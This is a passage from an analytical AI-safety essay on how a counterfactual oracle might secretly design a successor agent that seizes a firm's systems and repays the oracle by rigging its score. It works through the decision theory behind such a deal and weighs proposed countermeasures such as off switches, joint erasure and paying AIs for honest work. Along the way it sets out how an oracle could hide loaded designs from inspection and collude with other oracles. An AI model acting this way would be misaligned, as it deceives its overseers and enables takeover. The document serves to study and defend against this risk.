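A second program from the same paper, PrudentBot, comes closer to the functional successor. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs the further axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a FairBot might find a proof that the program that always defects cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that cooperates with everybody.

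Suppose an oracle gives a loaded design only when it can prove that the agent would repay, which is FairBot's rule. A successor built like PrudentBot would repay that oracle, but it would keep everything if the oracle handed out loaded designs without checking, since such an oracle would also have helped an agent that never repays. This is the same distinction as in the functional argument, and here it follows from two short programs, without appeal to intuitions about debts.

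The oracle's deal differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where both programs choose at once, because the successor can look up what the oracle did. This makes the oracle's task easier. A successor that repays whenever the record shows that the oracle supplied its design doesn't need to prove anything about the oracle, so there is no circular reasoning for Löb's theorem to resolve.

Searching for proofs takes a lot of computing, and Barasz and colleagues admit that their programs are often very inefficient. They note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length will still cooperate with itself if the limit is high enough. Critch (2016) extends the result to agents with bounded resources. No comparable method exists for proving what a large trained network would do after months of running a firm's purchasing, so these results help most with agents written by hand.

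Proof-based agents can also reject a good option because they have proved that it would turn out badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. It can find a valid proof that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5, since in logic a false supposition implies anything. In the same way, an agent that looked ready to repay could prove that repaying would be a disaster and, because of that proof, never repay. An oracle would catch this if it tried and failed to prove that the agent would repay, but not if it relied on the agent's general good sense.

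### A successor smarter than its designer

A purchasing agent able to take over a firm may well be more intelligent than the oracle that designed it. Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem of designing a more intelligent successor "robust delegation". The designer has all the power in the sense that it decides what to build, but the successor has it in the sense that it is so much more intelligent.

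An oracle can't foresee every move of such an agent, but it only needs to know whether the agent will end up raising the oracle's score. Someone driving to a new city can similarly plan the route in advance and leave the details for later. Demski and Garrabrant use the term Vingean reflection for this kind of trust, which is based on reasons rather than on predicting each act.

Löb's theorem, which helped the two FairBots, is an obstacle here. Suppose the successor will act only on what it has proved, using the same axioms as the oracle. The oracle would like to reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so whatever it does will be right. To do this, the oracle must prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this about a statement also prove the statement itself, so the oracle's axioms would prove that 1 equals 2.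 A consistent oracle therefore cannot vouch for all the reasoning of a successor as strong as itself.

The oracle could vouch for a successor with weaker axioms than its own, but if that successor designed another agent, that agent's axioms would have to be weaker still.

This obstacle, often called the Löbian obstacle, need not prevent the deal. The oracle wants only one act from its successor, and it may be able to prove directly from the design that the agent will perform it, as with a fixed rule to change the score. The obstacle matters if the agent will deliberate in July and repay only if it then proves that repaying is best. To predict the outcome, the oracle would have to either carry out that deliberation itself or trust reasoning it can't check.

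An agent that trusts its future self without any reason avoids the inconsistency but is liable to put things off forever, because it always expects to do them later. A successor that sincerely meant to pay the oracle could plan every day to correct the score tomorrow, until the oracle's episode was over and it was too late. Demski and Garrabrant say that the positive results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome.

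The successor's goals might also change as it reflects on them. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that the result is hard to predict for AIs trained to seek reward. A goal such as "maximize the current reward" gives an AI little reason to pass that goal on to its future self, so even a slight interest in the long term could prevail. Concepts like reward may also stop making sense to an AI that finds it has complete control over how rewards are set. Such changes could spread between copies of the AI through shared memory.

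The agent's character may change between the oracle's tests and the agent's decision whether to repay. The problem is worst for an agent that repays from a minor motive, such as slight gratitude, which could disappear from its reasoning unnoticed. An agent that follows functional decision theory may be a safer choice if its decision theory is stable, but that is a large assumption.

### An agent that works out the forecast

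Even an updateless successor may keep everything if it has enough computing power to repeat the oracle's reasoning. By July it controls the computers that hold the oracle's program and the question from January. It can rerun the forecast, see that the answer was "repay", and treat that answer as a mathematical fact that its actions can't change. It then has no reason to repay. An oracle that foresees this will give the firm a different design.

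Decision theorists call this the "agent simulates predictor" problem and usually attribute it to Gary Drescher. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes it for the version of Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in one box and possibly $1,000,000 in the other. The agent looks for a proof that some act would bring it $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof.

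In the bad case, the agent can search through proofs of any length but uses weak axioms, while the predictor uses stronger axioms but searches only proofs up to a fixed length. The agent can therefore calculate what the predictor did before choosing its own act. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes both either way. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

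The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent now has the stronger axioms but can't search far enough to calculate the predictor's answer in advance. It can still prove in a few steps that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and earns a thousand times as much as the agent with the longer search.

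A commenter on the post points out that, in the bad case, the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Perhaps an agent with no grounds for trusting a predictor is right to take both boxes. If so, the successor's decision depends on whether it can recognize the oracle as a good forecaster without first working out what the oracle forecast.

Soares and Fallenstein give a simpler case in which the better predictor does worse. A person and an agent that can simulate the person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to foresee their number, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It gets the smaller amount because it treats the person's number as a fact to which it can only respond. In the oracle's deal, the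 same habit would keep a potential successor from existing.

### Deciding before knowing too much

One solution is for the agent to choose its policy early. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs it briefly, chooses a policy using those rough beliefs, and only then runs it longer to get the knowledge the policy requires. When it chooses, it hasn't yet worked out the prediction, so it can still see that agents with a policy of taking one box tend to find a full box.

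The post applies this to a case much like the oracle's deal. Somebody designs an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary goal. The designer has studied the code carefully and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never existing would be worse for it. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But if its initial information includes axioms about itself or data from its senses, it may immediately infer that it exists, and then the method fails.

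This arrangement would suit an oracle less intelligent than its successor. The oracle only has to reproduce the brief calculation that fixes the policy, not everything the successor thinks by July. That calculation could take little enough computation for the oracle to run, even if the rest is far beyond its abilities.

It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose. An agent that chooses too early has chaotic beliefs and may commit itself to something absurd, while one that waits too long already knows the fact it was meant to set aside. The post offers no principle for finding the right moment and calls the method a dirty hack. An oracle writing the source code could pick a moment that leads to repayment, but one that supplies a training recipe would have to guess which moment the agent will pick, if it picks one at all.

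Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains why the problem is so hard. In the simple models, an updateless agent knows all of mathematics from the start and only has observations left to make. Its earliest self is as clever as its later selves, so it can list what to do in every situation, and they only have to follow the list. A real agent also learns more mathematics as it goes, and its earliest self can't write a list covering discoveries it can't yet understand. Instead, it has to choose a complicated program and hand control to it.

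The successor's early version has to control a later, more powerful version that it doesn't fully understand, and the oracle has the same problem with the successor. Suppose that in March the successor adopts a policy of repaying the oracle. By July it may understand things it couldn't have considered in March, and the policy will hold only if the March version found a way to bind the July version. If it couldn't, the oracle probably couldn't either, since it came earlier and may have known less.

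A more intelligent agent won't necessarily adopt a policy of repaying the oracle. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post on LessWrong, argues that acting on new information helps an agent in some situations and exposes it to exploitation in others. Any rule for choosing when to act on new information depends on what the agent believed at the start, so two very capable agents with different starting beliefs could adopt quite different policies. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. The reply accepted this but said that the past self must still decide which responses to want.

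Another commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent ignores its observations when choosing a policy but accepts the results of its calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to think less clearly. It would probably repay the oracle, but keep everything if it had enough computing power to reproduce the oracle's forecast. So the oracle would have to predict both how its successor reasons and how much computing power it will have in July.

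### Why people can't make the same deal

Some defenders of functional decision theory warn that it offers little hope to people who want such a deal themselves, such as releasing an AI in return for half of whatever it goes on to control. Suppose people study the AI's code, understand part of it and put the chance that it will share at one half. They expect to get a quarter of everything on average, which seems better than they would do with the next AI, so they release it. But they would also have released it if it were going to keep everything, because they couldn't tell the difference. The AI therefore gains nothing by sharing and has no reason to do it.

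What matters to the AI is whether, given its exact code, people's decision depended on what it would later do. It doesn't help if they are somewhat better than chance at telling trustworthy AIs from untrustworthy ones in general. An AI that intends to share wants people to be able to read its intentions, while one that doesn't intend to share wants them to believe they can. If people can't understand parts of the AIs' reasoning, both kinds can offer the same reassurances. An AI could even hide a feature that only someone much better at reading AIs would notice, and keep its bargains only with those who could notice it.

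Asking for less makes the condition easier to meet, but perhaps not easy enough. Suppose people want only one part in 10^24 of what the AI controls. By the formula c/V < 1 − q/p, they need to be only about one part in 10^24 more likely to release an AI that shares than one that doesn't. But an AI that can review how people examined it may see that they looked in the wrong place, and become extremely sure that its later choice never affected their decision. Reaching odds of 10^24 to 1 takes about as much evidence as correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row, and a very capable AI might be able to gather that much.

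People would also have to explain what they wanted done with their share in terms the AI couldn't misread. Anyone able to check all of this could instead build an AI that helps them without a bargain.

A capable oracle avoids some of these problems. Its goal is easy to specify, since a high score is a number in a known place. If it writes the source code, the successor has no chance to hide anything from it beforehand. It may also understand the design far better than any person could, though if it supplies a training recipe instead, it has much the same trouble with opaque weights as people do.

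If the oracle only guessed which kind of agent it was designing, the record of January's session may show this, and a functional successor will then see that it owes nothing. If the oracle asks for only a millionth of the successor's power, the successor needs to be more confident that the oracle guessed before it refuses, but only about as confident as it would be that 20 tosses of a fair coin won't all land heads.

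The claim that a party able to check the bargain doesn't need one seems to apply to oracles at least as well as to people, since an oracle that can set its successor's goal can make repayment part of that goal. Only an oracle that can read the full design but can't set the agent's goal would then need the bargain. This case is fairly narrow, but people might create it on purpose, because keeping control of the agent's goal looks like a safety measure.

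### How good the test has to be

An imperfect test may be enough. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 workable designs would repay the oracle, and that the oracle has a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, both for designs that would repay and for those that would not. The test passes 180 of the 200 that would repay and 80 of the 800 that would not, so 180 of the 260 designs that pass, or 69 per cent, would repay. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time passes 120 that would repay and 320 that would not, which lowers the share to 27 per cent.

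On the earlier figures, the oracle needs about an 8 per cent chance of repayment before it gives the well-hidden design and 83 per cent before it gives the costly one. It doesn't need a test for the well-hidden design, since a design picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of repayment. The 90 per cent test isn't accurate enough for the costly design, which would need a test with an accuracy above about 95 per cent.

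The share of designs that would repay matters as much as the quality of the test.

| Share of designs that would repay | No test | Passed a 60% test | Passed a 90% test | Passed a 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

If only one design in a hundred would repay, the oracle needs the 90 per cent test to justify even the well-hidden design, and the 99 per cent test won't justify the costly one. The oracle also needs good prediction if a successor that refuses to repay would wreck the scoring. The well-hidden design then requires about an 81 per cent chance of repayment, so passing the 90 per cent test is no longer enough when one design in five would repay.

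The oracle could make up for a poor test by repeating it, if the errors were independent. Two passes on the 90 per cent test raise the chance from 69 to about 95 per cent. With the 60 per cent test, a design must pass eight times in a row before the chance exceeds 83 per cent, and only about one design in 260 would do so. In practice, though, an oracle that misreads a design once will probably misread it the same way again.

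These calculations treat the share of payers as fixed, but for functional agents it depends on whether the oracle tests them. Suppose that 50 of the 200 payers would repay regardless, out of gratitude or because their design forces them to. The other 150 are functional and repay only if the oracle could tell that they would. If the oracle relies on the 20 per cent figure and picks at random, those 150 have no reason to repay. The true chance is then 5 per cent, which is too low even for the well-hidden design. With a 60 per cent test, an agent that would repay is one and a half times as likely to pass as one that wouldn't. This justifies a repayment of up to a third of what power is worth to the agent, so the functional agents repay and the chance returns to 27 per cent. The test has to respond to how the agent decides, not just to its family of designs.

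Searching harder for a payer can make the oracle's confidence misleading. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the candidate that scores best on an imperfect measure tends to be worse than its score suggests, and that a large enough search is bound to include candidates that work against the measure. Among a million designs, for example, ten refusers might imitate a payer so well that they get a perfect score. They would barely affect the test's accuracy, which would still be 90 per cent. But if only ten true payers also got a perfect score, an oracle that picked a top-scoring design would be as likely to get a refuser as a payer. Those odds would rule out the costly design, but they are still six times better than the well-hidden design requires.

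## Whether designers could stop the deal

An oracle that can hide a design well accepts such poor odds of repayment that people gain little by making its forecasts slightly worse. But they control other parts of the deal. The oracle expects to benefit when br > (h − l)/(R − l), where b is the successor's chance of gaining power, r is its chance of repaying, and h, l and R are the oracle's rewards for an honest answer, a failed deal and a successful deal. People can try to lower r by making the successor unwilling to repay. They can lower b by taking away the means or the time it needs to gain power. Or they can change the rewards until the oracle no longer expects to benefit.

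Armstrong proposed most of the known remedies in late 2019, after describing the chain of counterfactual oracles, but he didn't think any of them was a clean solution. He preferred to make sure that no misaligned AI ever arises, since the chain has to end with one. But two oracles can create a misaligned AI together, so this remedy works only if people have already stopped oracles from exchanging designs.

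### Successors that only look forward

Armstrong suggests that people with some control over which agents get built allow only agents that look forward and have no interest in using oracles to influence the past. This restriction targets r. A causal successor would qualify.

When the oracle writes the design, though, the engineers have to recognize one that would repay from code they didn't choose. Suppose again that 200 of every 1,000 workable designs would repay, and that the engineers reject nine in ten of those and none of the others. That leaves 20 designs that would repay and 800 that wouldn't, so a design picked at random would have only a 2.4 per cent chance of repaying, below the 8 per cent or so that the well-hidden design needs. But an oracle with a test that is right 90 per cent of the time would pass 18 of the 20 and 80 of the 800, so a design that passed would have about an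 18 per cent chance of repaying. To stop this oracle, the engineers would have to reject more than 96 per cent of the designs that would repay.

Designers would also have to screen for more than an agent's decision theory, because even an agent that follows causal decision theory may repay its helpers if it cares about them slightly. And a firm can screen only its own agents, but Armstrong's chain can start from a misaligned AI that anyone built.

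### Less time to repay

Armstrong also suggests using only oracles that predict a few minutes ahead. An agent would then have to come into existence, take over whatever it needed and reward the oracle within those minutes, so b would be close to zero. He infers that people can safely allow an oracle longer answers if its prediction period is shorter.

For the purchasing agent, this means scoring the design within minutes, before anyone knows whether it saves money, so the firm would have to reward a design for looking good. Redwood Research calls what reward-seeking AIs tend to produce under such scoring "Potemkin work", after the fake villages with handsome fronts. Scoring this early would lower the risk that the agent repays the oracle, but raise the risk that the oracle's design is simply bad.

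To get more useful work out of such AIs, Redwood Research proposes chaining forecasts together, which rewards long-term results while keeping episodes short. The firm could score January's design by a forecast, made a week later, of how much the agent will have saved by July. It would score that forecast against the next week's, and so on until the real figure arrived. But if the successor will control the accounts by July and inflate the savings, accurate forecasts will predict the inflated figure from the start. January's oracle would then be rewarded within a week for something its successor does six months later. Redwood Research also warns that long-term incentives could leave an AI more open to manipulation from outside.

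Time limits also assume that the oracle cares only about its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a post from March 2026, gives some reasons to doubt this. Pretraining text tends to treat an AI as a single entity with one name, so early in reinforcement learning a model may seek reward for every instance that shares its weights. Training the model to have a consistent persona may strengthen this tendency, and the goal could survive if later training puts little pressure on it. An oracle with this goal would accept a reward given to another instance next year. Time limits also don't prevent deals that use simulated reward.

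Armstrong also proposes that everyone agree on a date that no oracle's prediction period covers. If the date is 1 July, nobody may ask an oracle on 30 June about prices on 2 July. An AI that takes power after 1 July can't reward any oracle consulted before that date, so the chain breaks there. The earlier oracles are safe as long as no misaligned AI arises before the date without their help.

cousin_it had considered a similar rule, under which nobody would use an oracle while another's prediction period was still running, and saw two drawbacks that apply here as well. The whole world would have to go along with it, and people would be tempted to bend it because longer forecasts are worth more. The agreed date also does nothing about an oracle that gives a design in January and gets its score in June, since the whole deal fits on one side of it.

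Developers could instead try to prevent repayment by not keeping records. Redwood Research suggests this for AIs that monitor other AIs. If nobody stores what the monitor wrote, no later AI can reward that particular piece of work, and the developers lose little because they can run the monitor again on the same input. The firm could likewise delete the oracle's session once its score was final. But it has to keep the answer until July to score it, and by then the purchasing agent will have been in control for two months. A successor with the oracle's program could probably also work out from its own design roughly what question the firm had asked, and then run copies of the session.

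### Hiding all the answers together

The remedy aimed most directly at counterfactual oracles is Armstrong's proposal to change what counts as an erasure. An oracle normally predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer. Under Armstrong's proposal, it would predict what would happen if nobody read its answer or any other oracle's answer published during its prediction period. Monday's oracle would then no longer expect anyone to read Tuesday's forecast, so it would no longer expect Tuesday's AI to exist and reward it.

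The same change ends the exchange of designs between two oracles. Oracle A gained from the exchange only when an erasure hid its own answer and people read B's. If A earns reward only when both answers are hidden, it gets no reward when people read B's answer, and including a design can only reduce A's accuracy.

The oracles would need to share one random device. If each had its own device that hid one answer in a hundred, two oracles' answers would both be hidden once in 10,000 times, and five oracles' answers would all be hidden once in ten billion. A shared device would hide all the answers one time in a hundred, however many oracles there were, but everybody would lose access to every oracle at the same time.

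Armstrong himself cautions that people would have to identify all the oracles concerned, including those that competitors or governments run in secret. One commenter suggested that the problem can arise even without a deal, imagining several groups that each build an oracle to forecast the stock market, with separate random devices. When one group's forecast is hidden, the others' forecasts still move the market, so the oracles might gradually learn manipulative predictions from each other.

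cousin_it noted that if people come to rely on oracles for safety work, misaligned AI becomes more likely in the world where the oracles are silent, which is the world they predict. Hiding every answer at once makes that world even more dangerous. An AI that arises there without any oracle's help can still make a deal with an oracle whose period it falls in, though the deal can't be passed further back.

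A comment on *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* proposes a version that needs no list. Each oracle would predict what would happen if its own program output nothing wherever it was run. When another commenter asked how the second oracle would know about the first one's silence, the proposer answered that each oracle could search its simulated world for every computation with the same logical structure as its own and delete the result. This would be like simulating a world in which every attempt to calculate the millionth digit of pi produces 7, and even the mathematics books give it as 7. The proposer conceded that formally specifying what counts as a computation might be hard, and MacAskill's example of the two calculators suggests that it might be impossible.

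Another commenter suggests that the oracle return an error if its simulated world contains a misaligned AI. For instance, if only molecular nanotechnology could break through people's defenses, a program could search the simulation for nanotechnology. A broader search could look for anything trying to influence the oracle's answer. But people in the simulated world do that too, for example when they run a medical trial to report its result. The search would therefore have to exempt anything that thinks with neurons, and an AI could then escape notice by building itself out of neurons.

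### Shutting the oracle down

Armstrong also suggests guarding each oracle with a system that shuts it down, with no reward or a negative one, if a takeover seems imminent. The oracle then has no reason to help create a successor unless the successor can disable this off switch before the oracle's period ends. Armstrong thinks an off switch may be easier to defend against another AI than against the AI it controls, which is the case safety researchers usually worry about.

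He combines this with a steep discount on later reward. Suppose an oracle forecasts some quantity for every day of the coming year. After an erasure, it earns reward continuously for its accuracy, but reward counts for much less the later it comes. If people shut the oracle down before the year ends, it loses all the reward it has earned.

Say that 95 per cent of the discounted reward falls before any agent could take power, and that honest work earns 0.8 out of a possible 1. The agent can improve only the last 5 per cent, so the deal yields at most

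0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81.

This assumes that the agent is certain to take power and repay, and that including its design doesn't reduce the oracle's accuracy. If the deal also adds a probability q of shutdown, it is worth 0.81(1 − q). That is less than 0.8 when q is above 0.01/0.81, so a shutdown risk of about 1.2 per cent removes the gain.

| Share of discounted reward that comes after the takeover | Most the deal can yield | Shutdown risk that removes the gain |
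|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.802 | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.81 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 11% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

I think this is the strongest of Armstrong's remedies, because it doesn't require people to catch most takeovers. But the discount makes the oracle less useful. If an agent would need two months to take power, the weight on reward has to halve about every two weeks for 95 per cent of the reward to come before then. Accuracy six months ahead then counts about one eight-thousandth as much as accuracy on the first day, so the oracle has almost no reason to predict that far ahead accurately.

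Armstrong needs the reward to stay provisional so that a shutdown can cancel what the oracle has already earned, but this creates another weakness. A successor that controls the records before the end of the year could raise the early scores as well as the late ones. The deal would then yield 1, and only a shutdown risk above 20 per cent would deter the oracle. To prevent this, people would have to store the early scores in a form that they could destroy but nobody could alter.

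Designers would also have to notice the takeover in time, which is hard if the agent keeps buying supplies well in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out shutdowns that would have happened anyway. If false alarms also shut down honest oracles, only the extra risk the deal adds discourages it. A shutdown also can't cancel simulated reward.

### Making the oracle ignore offers

In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong had already devised a way to stop acausal trade. In his example, one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and they can't communicate. Each can make either ten of what the other wants or one of what it wants itself. They reason alike, so each makes ten for the other. Now suppose a random event determines whether the paperclip AI is switched on, and almost always switches it on. Its new goal is the number of paperclips minus the number there would have been if it had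 stayed off. The staple AI can't tell whether the other is on, so it would make ten paperclips either way. Trading therefore adds nothing to the paperclip AI's score, while making a paperclip itself adds one. If the staple AI is changed in the same way, the trade ends.

*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* explains that this subtraction doesn't work on the oracles' deal, because the future agent can probably see what the oracles did. The agent would reward an oracle that supplied a design and give nothing to one that was never switched on, so the subtraction wouldn't reduce the reward.

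In December 2019 Armstrong tried a decision rule that ignores all offers. The oracle has a default answer, such as a blank page. It first supposes that its decision procedure gives this default wherever anything computes it, including in other oracles' predictions, and works out how everyone else would then act. It then holds their actions fixed and chooses its real answer by ordinary causal reasoning. In the exchange of designs, A first supposes that it gives a blank page. A blank page can't lead anyone to build an agent that rewards B, so B has no reason to include a design and answers honestly. A takes B's honesty as given, so its own best answer is also honest. B could try to force the exchange by committing to include a design whatever A does, so A also has to check whether B would have any reason to do that if B couldn't influence A.

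An agent that follows this rule misses out on good deals. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong expects it to design a successor that accepts offers, because it would do better with one. This is a problem for an oracle whose job is to design agents. The rule also doesn't prevent the single oracle's deal. Giving the firm a design for an agent that will repay the oracle is a causal way to earn reward, so the second step of the rule would recommend it.

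The rule requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. Armstrong would tell it to behave as the oracle in this box, answering this question at this time, even if it is really somewhere else. If this worked, it would also deal with simulated reward. A commenter objected that anyone simulating the oracle could include the same instruction in the simulation. One reply was that the oracle could give zero probability to worlds in which another AI is simulating it, but its makers would have to build in that belief beforehand, since they can't rely on adding it to the question.

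Redwood Research suggests training AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers. Developers would train copies of a model in situations that look identical but have reward functions written by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on their own reward function. This might make an oracle indifferent to a stranger's promises. I doubt it would help against a successor that rewards the oracle by making its answer come true, because that reward comes through the developers' own scoring.

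### Paying the oracle well for honest work

People can also offer the oracle a better deal than its successor would. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) argues that developers should give an AI nearly everything it wants that takes few resources to provide, as long as they don't catch it acting dangerously. A high score takes almost none. The post compares such wants to hunger, which is harmless in people who can get food honestly, though almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

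Raising the reward for honest work makes the break-even condition much harder to meet. When honest work earned 0.8, br had to exceed only about 0.05 with the well-hidden design. If people raise that reward to 0.98, and the loaded design still scores 0.01 less when the deal fails, br has to exceed 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33. If the successor has a 60 per cent chance of gaining power, the oracle now needs about a 56 per cent chance of repayment, up from 8 per cent.

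An oracle that hides its design better can undo the effect of higher pay. The higher pay cuts the oracle's possible gain from 0.2 to 0.02, but if better hiding also cuts its loss tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the required br goes back to about 0.05. Good pay therefore has to come with inspection. Suppose an oracle gets 0.5 if it is caught giving a loaded design and is certain of repayment if it isn't. To make honesty the better choice, the firm would have to catch 40 per cent of loaded designs at ordinary pay of 0.8, but only 4 per cent at 0.98.

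Redwood Research proposes finding the right reward by experiment. Developers look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of whatever it most wants that they can easily provide, and a 1 per cent chance of some neutral outcome. They give it that reward for every task on which it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. In theory, an AI with no other unintended wants won't attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will deliver the reward. If it is 70 per cent confident, the threshold is about 69 per cent. This is higher than the oracle's 0.33 because a failed takeover is assumed to forfeit the reward, whereas a loaded design that fails may never be noticed.

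The oracle might not believe the developers' offer to pay. Developers can put almost any belief into an AI, so the oracle has reason to distrust what it seems to know about their record of paying. An oracle that answers one question and shuts down also never sees whether they pay.

Developers also have to know what the oracle wants. Redwood Research offered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it reluctantly took the donation, and in the other it refused to choose. Both times it denied having hidden wants, which may have been true, or it may have sensed that such wants were unwelcome. The experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward in score would influence some models, although they didn't test offering one for honesty.

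If the oracle would value a score of 10 and its successor could write one in, a score of 0.98 for honest work is too low to deter it, because the deal would be worth taking whenever br exceeded about 0.001. For an AI that no guaranteed reward would satisfy, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests a lottery. An AI that appears to cooperate gets the maximum reward with a probability equal to 0.99 plus a hundredth of its task score, and an AI caught subverting its developers gets nothing. The lottery helps only if the developers' maximum is as good to the oracle as the successor's, so there must be a limit to how much the oracle can value reward.

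High reward could also bring out an AI's ambition. If its unintended aims are mostly reward with a little ambition, satisfying its desire for reward leaves ambition as the stronger motive, although the AI will still be anxious not to get caught. An ambitious oracle might then design a successor that shares its ambition. An oracle that gets a reward of 0.98 for any answer that isn't visibly dangerous also gains little more by giving a good one. Commenters on drafts of Redwood Research's proposal disagreed sharply about whether satisfied AIs would do worse work. Some saw no reason why they would, and others were nearly certain that they would. Developers can at least test this on tasks they know how to score.

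Redwood Research doesn't expect payment to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than people, since they could take what they wanted. This objection is weaker for an oracle in a box. The successor might be that powerful, but nobody has to satisfy it if the oracle never supplies its design. The offer therefore only has to restrain the oracle while it chooses its answer.
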